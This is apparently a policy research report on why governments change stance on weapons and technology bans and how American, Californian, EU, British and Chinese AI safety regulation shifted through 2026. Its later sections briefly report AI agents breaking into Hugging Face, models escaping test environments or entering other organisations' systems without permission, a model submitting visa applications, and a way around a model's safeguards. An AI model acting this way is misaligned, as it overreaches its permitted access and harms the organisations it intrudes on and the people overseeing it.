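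Pew Research Center has asked Americans for several years whether they feel more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 per cent in late 2022 to 52 per cent in the summer of 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar, and then stayed almost flat, at 50 per cent in 2025. A forecaster could not have used this trend to predict when any law would pass. All these surveys predate the AI incidents of 2026, which may have increased both the number of voters who care about AI and the number who want rules.

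### What a poll is worth to a forecaster

The size of a majority is a poor guide to whether a government is about to move, because similar majorities also come before refusals. Most Americans surveyed in 2013 and 2018 opposed autonomous weapons, but three administrations have turned down a treaty. Australian support for research cloning barely changed between 2001 and 2006, yet Parliament banned the practice and then allowed it. These cases suggest that a favourable majority is probably not much more common before a government changes its stance than before it refuses to.

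European policy matches the majority two-thirds of the time, but that figure describes the policies in place at one moment, many of them old. If 70 per cent of people want a law that their government opposes, the law's chance of passing next year is likely to be far lower than two in three, because most policies don't change in any given year.

A change in the polls deserves more weight if more people name AI among the issues that will decide their vote, because this gives ministers a new reason to act, particularly before an election. A question asked in the same words each year can show this change, whereas results from differently worded polls may differ only because of the wording. It also helps to know whether people still support a policy after hearing the strongest argument against it, since the government's opponents will use that argument once a bill is introduced.

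## Which explanation fits best when the cases are compared?

None of the four explanations fits every case. A rival explanation, how much a government stood to lose from the ban, fits best. Governments tended to join bans when they had little to lose and to refuse or leave them when they had a lot to lose. Coalition pressure was about as common before refusals as before shifts, though it often explains why a government had to decide when it did. These results rest on ten decisions, and changing one doubtful score weakens them considerably.

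### Ten decisions side by side

Governments changed their stance in six of the ten decisions in the table, and in the other four they could have but did not. Eight of the ten form pairs in which governments faced much the same question: Britain and the United States on landmines in 1997, Finland and Norway on leaving the landmine treaty, Australia and Germany on research cloning, and the Netherlands and the United States on autonomous weapons. Germany is counted as not changing because it kept its ban on research cloning, and its vote for the UN declaration did not alter its domestic policy.

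A factor is "present" if it existed before the decision and pushed towards the move that the government made or declined. It is "absent" if it was missing or pushed the other way, and "unclear" if the evidence is thin or mixed. Public opinion counts as present only if the polls had moved or voters had started to care, so a favourable majority alone is not enough. The last column is "present" when a ban was cheap and the move was towards it, or expensive and the move was away from it.

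| Decision | Shift? | Expert advice | Public opinion | Coalition pressure | Military assessment | Change of government | New threat | Favourable cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, lasers, 1995 | Yes, towards a ban | Absent: Red Cross meetings ended in 1991 | Unclear: good press, little interest | Present: campaigners and 25 states | Present: senior officers saw little use | Absent: Clinton since 1993 | Present: Chinese laser on sale | Present: weapon little valued |
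| Britain, landmines, 1997 | Yes, towards a ban | Absent: party promise came first | Unclear: few votes at stake | Present: campaign and 60 states | Unclear: previous government kept some mines | Present: Labour elected | Absent: none | Present: little need for mines at home |
| US, landmines, 1997 | No, refused to sign | Absent: rival military studies only | Unclear: few votes at stake | Present: campaign and 97 states | Absent: serving chiefs opposed | Absent: Clinton re-elected | Absent: none | Absent: Korea and smart mines |
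| US, landmines, since 2004 | Yes, five times, both ways | Absent: internal reviews | Absent: few voters noticed | Unclear: felt in 2014, ignored in 2020 | Absent: advice barely changed | Present: party had changed each time | Unclear: cited in 2020, not 2022 | Unclear: mines seldom used |
| Finland, landmines, 2025 | Yes, out of the ban | Absent: comments came afterwards | Unclear: politicians led the initiative | Present: neighbours moved first | Present: armed forces reported first | Absent: same government since 2023 | Present: Russia's war | Present: long Russian border |
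| Norway, landmines, 2025 | No, stayed in | Unclear: no inquiry known | Unclear: no polls known | Present: five allies leaving | Unclear: no published case for mines | Absent: same prime minister | Present: Russia's war | Absent: short Arctic border |
| Australia, cloning, 2006 | Yes, away from a ban | Present: Lockhart report | Absent: polls nearly flat | Absent: UN vote went the other way | Absent: no military stake | Absent: Howard since 1996 | Absent: none | Unclear: treatments unproven |
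| Germany, cloning, 2005 | No, kept its ban | Unclear: academies advised the UN | Unclear: no polls known | Absent: UN vote went the other way | Absent: no military stake | Absent: same chancellor since 1998 | Absent: none | Unclear: treatments unproven |
| Netherlands, autonomous weapons, 2022 | Yes, towards a treaty | Present: 2021 report | Unclear: no sign that voters cared | Present: many states in favour | Unclear: advisers also urged investment | Unclear: new coalition, same leader | Absent: none favouring a ban | Present: ban on fully autonomous weapons only |
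| US, autonomous weapons, 2025 | No, refused a treaty | Absent: none known for a treaty | Absent: steady majority, low priority | Present: about 100 states | Absent: weapons highly valued | Absent: both parties refuse | Absent: rivals a reason to refuse | Absent: large programmes |

A factor that was present before every shift may be necessary for one. No factor was clearly present before all six shifts, but cost comes closest. It was present before four and unclear before the other two, while every other factor was absent before at least one. For example, the United States dropped its opposition to the laser ban without a new president, and Britain gave up landmines without a new threat.

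Expert advice, military assessment, change of government and cost were never present without a shift, so each may be sufficient for one. But the first three were each present only twice. If two "present" scores fell at random among ten rows, six of them shifts, both would land on shifts one time in three. Cost was present four times, always with a shift, which would happen by chance one time in fourteen. That is better evidence, but with seven columns to search, finding one such result by chance would not be very surprising.

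Advice is a poor explanation when the cases are compared. In 2002 the US President's Council on Bioethics recommended a moratorium on research cloning, but Congress did not pass one.

Coalition pressure was present before four of the six shifts and in three of the four refusals. Its likelihood ratio is about 0.9 (0.67 divided by 0.75), so it is almost no help in predicting which governments will move. Both governments in each pair score the same on it. Britain and the United States faced the same landmine campaign, and Finland and Norway watched the same allies leave. Cost differs within three of the four pairs. In the cloning pair, cost is unclear for both governments, and the clearest difference is Australia's expert inquiry.

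Having little to lose from a ban is not enough to make a government join it. The Marshall Islands has no army, yet it took 27 years to ratify the landmine treaty it had signed. A government with little to lose can join easily but has little reason to hurry. Something usually has to force a decision, such as an election, a signing date or a review written into law. The table can't test this part of the explanation because it includes only governments that faced a decision.

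### What ten cases cannot show

The score for Norway's costs is doubtful. Its border with Russia is short and remote, but a Norwegian general could reasonably argue that the landmine ban is costly for any country next to Russia. If the score is changed to "present", cost no longer looks sufficient, because Norway stayed in the treaty anyway. The likelihood ratio for cost becomes 2.7, and the probability of getting a pattern that fits at least this well by chance rises from one in fourteen to about one in four.

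Australia's rating for cost could arguably be changed from "unclear" to "absent", because Howard's cabinet thought the science too weak for the ban to be depriving patients of much. Cost would then not be a necessary condition either.

The table gives the American landmine reversals one row, although they were five decisions. If each had its own row, a change of government would be present before six of the ten shifts. Cost would be present before only four and unclear for the other six. A reader interested mainly in American policy should therefore give more weight to who holds office than the table suggests.

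Seven factors, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, and ten rows cover at most ten of them. Too few pairs of rows differ in only one factor to isolate each factor's effect, and factors that tend to occur together are especially hard to separate. The laser case, for example, supports the military and cost explanations equally.

The cases are not a random sample either. Four of the ten rows are American and five concern landmines. The refusals are less well documented, partly because governments rarely publish studies of what they decide not to do. Leaving them out would have been worse, because coalition pressure would then have looked like a leading cause.

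Finally, anyone filling in the table already knows what each government did. This is most likely to distort the cost scores, because officials who refuse a ban tend to stress what they would lose by accepting it. The most reliable cost scores rest on evidence from before the decision, such as the Army's admission in July 1995 that it had no specific tactics for its lasers, but Britain's score has much less evidence behind it.

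### Accounts of which weapons get banned

Legal scholars have mostly studied which weapons can be banned, not which governments will agree to a ban. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, reviewed the record from poison and crossbows to nuclear weapons and named six traits that affect whether a weapon can be regulated. Effectiveness is probably the most important. Governments rarely give up a weapon that can win a war or reach enemies that other weapons can't. For example, incendiary weapons cause terrible suffering, but they can reach soldiers inside fortifications, and the CCW restricts them only around civilians.

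Watts also found that governments resist bans on weapons that they have already fielded widely, that cause wounds field hospitals can treat, or that upset the existing military order. The medieval Church banned the crossbow, which threatened mounted nobles, but the ban never worked. Notorious weapons are easier to ban, while the record on new weapons is mixed.

Crootof (2015) identified eight traits that successful weapons bans had in common, counting a ban as successful only if governments both adopted it and largely obeyed it. The traits include low military value, other ways to do the same job, clear and narrow wording, and commitment from the states that matter. Arguing that a weapon causes needless suffering does little by itself, because advocates of nearly every modern ban have made that argument.

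Crootof (2015), in the Lawfare article *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, merged the two lists into twelve traits and used them to compare blinding lasers with autonomous weapons. Most of the traits favoured a ban on blinding lasers, but only one, an active campaign, favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, also thought a widely ratified treaty unlikely in the immediate future.

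Ten years later there is still no treaty, so Crootof and Watts were both right, but they gave different reasons. Crootof argued that autonomous weapons were already uniquely effective, while Watts put most weight on uncertainty about how effective they would be. We can't tell from the outcome which reason was correct. Twelve yes-or-no traits also allow 4,096 combinations, but Crootof reviewed only nine kinds of weapon and warfare, so these lists have the same weakness as the table to a greater degree.

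A weapon's traits can't explain why governments disagree about it. An anti-personnel mine worked as well for the British army in 1997 as for the American one, but the two countries differed in how much they expected to need it, which the cost column is meant to reflect. The mine's traits also stayed the same while American presidents reversed each other's landmine policies. Crootof treated the landmine treaty as a possible exception to the rule that governments keep effective weapons, partly because of Obama's 2014 policy. The reversals since then make that exception look weaker.

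Watts acknowledges that governments may refuse to ban a weapon but still accept limits on its use, as the United States has with landmines.

Scharre and Lamberth (2022) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that governments' desire for a ban depends on the weapon's military value and on how horrible they think it is. A successful ban also needs a clear line between what is allowed and what is banned, rules that armies can follow in combat, a way to check that others comply, and preferably only a few countries whose agreement is essential. Early twentieth-century limits on submarines failed partly because crews could not follow them in wartime.

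Scharre and Lamberth also argue that in war, fear of enemy reprisal restrains armies more than international disapproval does. Their argument is relevant to Finland, which gave up mines without matching restraint from Russia. But Russia was already outside the treaty when Finland joined in 2012, so the lack of reciprocity can't explain why Finland left in 2025. The war in Ukraine made it riskier for Finland to go without mines while Russia kept them.

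Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, studied campaigns rather than weapons. Campaigns do best when policy is uncertain, when they can redefine the issue, and when they have money and strong partners. They do worse when their goals are vague and governments aren't involved. The landmine campaign had a simple goal and Canada as a partner. The campaign on autonomous weapons has partners, but governments still disagree about which weapons a treaty should cover. Since both governments in a pair usually face the same campaign, Krause's conditions are better at predicting whether governments will consider an issue than which governments will change their stance.

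In an earlier paper, Krause asked whether the landmine success reflected a unique set of circumstances or a lasting change in security policy. *Changing History* (2017), a chapter on three arms treaties, gives a mixed answer. Campaigners used much of the same method against cluster munitions in 2008 but had to accept a narrower definition of the banned weapons. The 2013 Arms Trade Treaty was weaker still, with no enforcement and no rules on sales to armed groups. The chapter attributes the difference largely to whether substitutes existed. Advanced militaries could replace older cluster munitions with more accurate ones, but exporters had no substitute for selling arms. What governments would have to give up therefore affects a treaty's terms as well as who joins it, and a government may find a ban easy to accept because it helped write the exceptions.

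### Two cases outside the table

Britain's change of stance on cluster munitions is a harder test for the cost explanation than its change on landmines. The explanation predicts Britain's withdrawal of its oldest types in March 2007. But Britain meant to keep two others, including an artillery shell that it had fired in Iraq in 2003. The shell's bomblets had a self-destruct fuse, and the Ministry of Defence considered them reliable. Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced during treaty talks in Dublin in May 2008 that Britain would give up both types too, two days before the conference adopted the treaty.

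At the start of that month, a forecaster would have seen coalition pressure on Britain, with more than 100 governments about to meet and a strong campaign at home. The military assessment was against a ban, although several retired commanders publicly supported one. Brown had replaced Tony Blair eleven months earlier, but their party had been in power since 1997. The cost of a ban would have been unclear. A forecast based only on the ministry's view of what it needed would have wrongly predicted a refusal.

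The final text made the decision easier by exempting certain weapons with a few large bomblets that each seek out a single target, and by allowing members to fight alongside allies that still used cluster munitions. Coalition pressure still seems to have mattered more here than in most of the table's cases. Petrova emphasises praise as a motive for governments that back such bans, and Brown could expect some for giving up weapons still in service. The United States, which valued the weapons more, refused to join. Britain and the United States are therefore another pair of countries that faced similar outside pressure but had different amounts to lose and made different decisions.

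The cost explanation fits China's criminal ban on implanting gene-edited embryos better, but this case also involves a factor that the comparison leaves out. In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Health ministry rules from 2003 already forbade this, but they carried no criminal penalty of their own. In December 2019 a court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. A year later China's legislature made it a crime to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal, with up to seven years in prison in the worst cases. The law took effect on 1 March 2021.

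China gave up little by imposing the ban, which left laboratory research on edited embryos legal, and the government had no wish to defend He's experiment. China had no change of leader and no military stake in the technology. Scientists in China and abroad condemned He, but no organised group of governments pressed China for a criminal law. The obvious trigger was the scandal, which fits none of the seven columns.

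The closest thing to a scandal among the ten decisions was Hwang's cloning fraud before the Australian vote, and it was a reason to vote the other way. The choice of cases therefore affected the list of possible causes. A table of medical and industrial rules, which often follow accidents, would probably include a column for scandals.

Both governments changed their stance, so these cases can only test whether a factor is necessary. The Chinese case supports the cost explanation, while the British case leaves it in some doubt. Testing whether a low cost is sufficient would require a set of low-cost bans that governments had a chance to join, chosen without knowing which ones they joined.

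## How have governments shifted on AI safety regulation since 2023?

The United States has shifted the most on AI safety regulation since 2023, in both directions. President Trump revoked President Biden's AI safety order in January 2025. In June 2026 he signed his own order, which invites companies to let the government examine their most advanced models before release. Over the same period, California and the European Union put binding rules into force, Britain promised a law but postponed it, and China regulated chatbots closely but had no comparable law on severe risks. The US shift in 2026 most likely began with officials' alarm at a new model's hacking ability. Public alarm came later and helps explain why the White House and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord that September.

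The table places each government on the position scale for a single rule. That rule legally requires developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI models, to guard against serious harm by testing their models, reporting incidents or accepting audits.

| Government | Date | Document | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | 4, for a duty to report |
| | January 2025 | Revocation, then Executive Order 14179 | 0 |
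| | June 2026 | Order on AI innovation and security | 1 |
| | September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 1 |
| California | September 2024 | Veto of Senate Bill 1047 | 2 |
| | September 2025 | Senate Bill 53, in force from January 2026 | 3, then 4 |
| European Union | May 2024 | AI Act | 3 |
| | August 2025 | The Act's duties on general-purpose models | 4 |
| Britain | November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 1 |
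| | July 2024 | King's Speech | 2 |
| China | August 2023 | Interim Measures on generative AI | 4, mainly for content |
| | September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework | 1, for severe risks |

### The American reversal of January 2025

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make companies tell the Commerce Department when they were training a very large model and hand over the results of their safety tests. Companies did not have to pass any test, and the order did not stop them from releasing a model.

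Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI within hours of returning to office. Three days later, he told officials to end the measures that had followed from it (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). The change of government is the obvious cause, since Trump had campaigned on repeal. Presidents can also issue and revoke executive orders without a vote in Congress, so the United States reached step 4 and fell to 0 in under fifteen months.

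The Trump administration tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. The order could not cancel those laws by itself, and New York's governor signed a frontier AI law later that month. The order also promised a federal framework that would be "minimally burdensome", as the accounting firm EY notes, and the White House published one in March 2026.

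American officials took the same position abroad. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Michael Kratsios recalled that Vice President J.D. Vance had tried to turn the discussion "from safety to opportunity" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists the "rejection of global governance" among the speech's themes.

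### What changed in California between the veto and the law

In August 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and would have required their developers to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down and hire outside auditors every year. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused a disaster. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several large investors opposed the bill.

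Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how people used them, and might miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. He also wrote that California needed enforceable safeguards and should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. That puts him at step 2, in favour of binding rules but against this bill.

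On the day he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced an expert group to advise on a replacement. Its leaders were the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended that companies publish more about their safety practices, that the state collect incident reports and protect whistleblowers, and that outsiders be able to evaluate models. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, expanded a new one along these lines, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

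Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must report serious incidents to the state, usually within fifteen days, and can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require outside audits or a means of shutting a model down, and it leaves out Senate Bill 1047's provisions on liability for disasters.

The advisory explanation fits this case well, because the report came before the law and the law adopted much of it. But Newsom picked the panel after he had rejected the first bill, and Li, a panel member, had publicly criticised that bill. The legislature also compromised more than he did. The law he signed was much cheaper for developers than the first bill. Anthropic endorsed it, and the other large developers resisted it less. The panel's most useful contribution was probably a version of regulation that both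 sides could accept, much as the Lockhart report gave Australian backbenchers a text to vote on.

Federal policy had also changed between the two bills. In 2024, opponents could argue that the federal government was already addressing frontier models. By September 2025, Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI and the Senate had refused to block state AI regulation, which weakened that argument.

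On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a security evaluation. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The suit enforces the state's existing position on AI safety.

### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose AI models. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for severe risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations belongs to this group. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine developers for breaking them was due to begin a year later.

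The EU's AI Act nearly left out binding duties on general-purpose AI models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead. France and Germany both had AI start-ups that they hoped would compete with American companies. The European Parliament insisted on binding rules, negotiators limited the strictest ones to the largest models, and all the member states endorsed the text in February 2024. The three governments dropped their objection after other Europeans pressed them and the rules became less costly for their own companies.

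In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing other parts of the Act. Rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due in August 2026 and would be delayed to as late as December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products would wait until August 2028. The Commission said the delay was needed because the technical standards companies relied on were not ready. European companies had also asked for a delay, and American officials had complained about the burden on their firms. The proposal was a move away from restriction, but it does not count as a shift on the scale, because the law stands and the safety duties on the most powerful models kept their dates. A forecaster who tracked only whole steps on the scale would therefore miss it.

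In 2023, Britain's Conservative government proposed no new AI law and relied on existing regulators and voluntary testing. At Bletchley Park that November, it secured a declaration on the risks of frontier AI, signed by 28 countries and the EU. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's plans, repeated the promise in vaguer terms. The change of government explains the shift toward binding rules.

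British ministers did not introduce a bill in 2024 or 2025. In February 2025 Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of a summit in Paris, and by that summer ministers were talking about a wider bill in a later session of Parliament. Trump's return had made regulating riskier for Britain, which wanted American investment and a trade deal. Britain stays at step 2 because the government did not formally drop its promise, although its conduct in 2025 looked more like step 1. Voluntary testing has continued. Anthropic gave Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, access to its Fable 5 model before launch in June 2026.

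China has had binding rules on generative AI since 15 August 2023. Companies must register services they offer to the public and have them assessed for security, and the services must not produce content that threatens state power or social order. The final text was milder than the April draft and exempted systems that companies do not offer to the public. Officials wrote the rules mainly to control information, but could use the same registration system to hold back a dangerous model. For severe risks, such as losing control of an AI system, China has relied mostly on a voluntary framework published in 2024 and revised in 2025.

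In 2026 the United States and China also began to talk about AI risks. After a summit that September, the American side announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. When Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details. The talks are a small departure from the American position in February, when the government rejected global governance of AI. Neither government has committed to a rule, so neither has changed its stance on regulation.

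### The American turn of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and restricted access to selected organisations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and outgoing Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them about it, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026). Officials began drafting an order on reviewing such models.

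Trump was due to sign an order on early government access to AI models on 21 May but cancelled the event, saying he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. He signed a revised order on 2 June without a ceremony. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), the cancelled draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it, and the signed order reduced this to 30 days. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days.

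The order lets the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government early access to them. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) stresses that the order authorises no mandatory licence or approval. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that the order was still the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release.

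Ten days later, the Commerce Department issued a binding order after all, telling Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version for general use. Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but the technique exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, as The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department* (2026) reports. The same month, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's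 request.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and in August Meta disclosed that one of its models had reached beyond its test environment. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). That month the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction, and public attention to the risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

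The government had finished the review framework that the June order required but did not publish it. On 9 September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release it. Less than a week later, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) still described him as opposed to regulation.

The idea for the September accord came out of a conversation between Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for Xi late that month. Zuckerberg drafted the text and Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped win support for it, according to The Next Web's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026). Trump and the heads of six companies signed it on 29 September. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were at the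 lunch where the others agreed to it.

### What the accord asks of companies

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI, is two pages long. It calls on each company to set up four layers of checks on its frontier models:

- controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it breaks into systems;
- an internal team that checks the controls;
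- an outside auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of independent board members that receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

No dates were set until 3 December 2026, when the White House published a timetable agreed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. By 31 December each company is to form its team, hire its auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

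The accord is entirely voluntary and creates no legal duties or penalties, though its text leaves open the possibility of one day turning the measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. California's law, by contrast, carries fines but does not require audits.

A task force led by senior officials follows up on the accord. After a model Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, the task force told companies that it would not tolerate late notice of such incidents. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers and began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. It did not discuss new laws or rules, according to The Next Web's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

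The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, does have binding powers. In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer, and later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the task force. The investigation uses the agency's existing authority over unfair and deceptive practices, so it is not a change in the government's stance on new rules. It might still give the accord some legal force, because a company that publicly promises an audit and never commissions one could face a claim that it misled its customers.

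### Are voluntary commitments a shift at all?

A sceptic would say that nothing has changed. Joe Duball, an editor at a privacy professionals' association, concluded after the signing that the United States would keep its self-regulatory approach (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). When Trump signed the June order, the White House denied that it was overseeing all new models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already promised Biden in July 2023 that outsiders would test their models before release, so the companies were partly repeating old promises, which had not prevented the incidents of 2026.

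Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review framework is voluntary in name only. The best evidence is from June, when the government forced one company to withdraw its models and, two weeks later, another company delayed a launch at officials' request. In July the administration approved a general release by OpenAI. The think tank, which is close to the Democrats, calls Biden's rules small in comparison.

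Its argument shows that companies had reason to fear refusing, but two cases in one month are thin evidence of a settled system. The Commerce Department used export controls against two models from a single company and lifted the controls after eighteen days. These were actions against particular companies, not a stated rule. This report defines a stance as what a government has officially stated, and in June 2026 American practice was stricter than the official position.

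On 2 June, after spending its first year dismantling Biden's system, the administration adopted an official process for reviewing frontier models before release, which moved it from step 0 to step 1. The accord of 29 September added audits and later acquired deadlines, but it stayed at step 1. By this measure, the sceptics are right about September but wrong about June, and dating the change from the White House lunch would mean looking for its causes in the wrong months.

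### What best explains the American turn

Of the possible explanations, security assessments fit the June order best. The warnings about Mythos came in April, drafting followed, and the signed order gave the NSA the job of deciding which models matter. The NSA's findings are secret, so nobody outside the government can check whether they led to the decision or supported one already made. The military explanation also needs adjusting, because officials were weighing the danger of other people's use of AI as well as the value of their own. The administration stood to gain from the order. According to Klare, the president told the security agencies in a memorandum of 6 June to adopt AI faster, and the review process gives the government early access to the best models.

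The government's dispute with Anthropic complicates this account. In February the company had insisted that the Pentagon not use Claude to run autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring the company a "supply chain risk". A wish to punish Anthropic could help explain why the government acted so harshly on what the company calls weak evidence, but it cannot explain the request to OpenAI or an order that OpenAI and Google welcomed.

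The public alarm of July to September cannot have caused the June order, which came first, but public opinion probably did affect the accord. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September found that 73 per cent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought it would be good to slow AI down. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that anger over data centres also worried Republicans before the elections of 3 November. Trump had signed the June order in private, but in September he took questions on the White House driveway for half an hour with the executives behind him, which is consistent with trying to reassure voters.

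Company lobbying explains the accord's form better than its timing. The companies wrote their own commitments, and people who run or invest in AI firms gave some of the biggest personal donations in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a fund supporting Trump, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25 million. The alternative to the accord might have been much tougher. A draft Senate bill would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, though it would also have overridden state AI laws, as many companies wanted (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

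Expert advice played little part, since the task force commissioned its report on risks after the accord. Pressure from other governments also played little part, as far as the record shows. According to PPC Land, the European Commission confirmed on 1 June, the day before Trump signed, that it had an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos, but Trump's officials had written their first draft weeks earlier. A change of president doesn't explain the shift either, since Trump had been in office since January 2025.

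The cost explanation fits the whole sequence. The administration believed that binding rules would slow American companies in a race with China, so it accepted a process that promised early access and little delay. That belief also explains why it stopped at step 1. Mythos made it riskier to have no process, because banks, utilities and government networks might be exposed.

Incidents have influenced AI regulation less than their prominence suggests. The EU and California passed their laws before any of the break-ins of 2026, and Congress has passed nothing since. In early June, two House members, one from each party, had already published a draft bill that would require outside audits and incident reports. In September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their own AI bill. Senator John Kennedy tried to get the Senate to pass an AI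 "kill switch" bill without a formal vote, and Senator Mark Warner tried to advance a safety bill, but both attempts failed.

These failures are weak evidence of how many senators want a law. Kennedy needed unanimous consent, which a single objection can block, much like the consensus rule in Geneva. A Republican objection also stopped Warner's bill. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that talks between the parties on a broader bill had stalled by the morning of the accord. The accord therefore cannot have caused that breakdown, though it may have made it easier for senators to leave the subject until after the election.

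## How often do governments reverse, and how accurately can it be forecast?

Governments rarely reverse a policy in any one year, so always predicting no change is hard to beat. The best human forecasters do beat simple guesses on political questions up to about a year ahead, and language models had come close to them by late 2025. Forecasters mostly gave low odds to a new American AI law, and Congress has not passed one. But nearly all of these forecasts concerned binding rules, and none of those described below covered anything like the voluntary accord of September 2026.

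### A base rate for leaving the landmine treaty

A forecast should start from a base rate, which is how often an event has happened among comparable cases. The Ottawa Treaty took effect in March 1999 and has had about 150 members on average, or roughly 4,200 years of membership in total. Five members have left, which is a rate of about 0.12 per cent per member per year.

A simple formula turns a yearly rate into a chance over a longer period:

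chance of a shift within t years = 1 − e^(−rt)

Here r is the yearly rate, t is the number of years, and e is about 2.718. The term e^(−rt) is the chance that nothing happens in that time. When rt is small, the answer is close to rt. When rt is large, multiplying the rate by the years overstates the chance. For example, a yearly rate of 30 per cent over five years would give 150 per cent, which is impossible, while the formula gives 78 per cent.

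Six NATO members have a land border with Russia: Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Norway and Poland. All but Norway have left the treaty. The table gives estimates of Norway's chance of leaving within five years, based on three comparison groups. For the six, it counts only years when a country belonged to both NATO and the treaty.

| Comparison group | Exits | Years of membership | Yearly rate | Norway's chance within five years |
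|---|---|---|---|---|
| All members since 1999 | 5 | about 4,200 | 0.12% | 0.6% |
| The six NATO neighbours of Russia | 5 | about 106 | 4.7% | 21% |
| The same six since February 2022 | 5 | about 23 | 22% | 66% |

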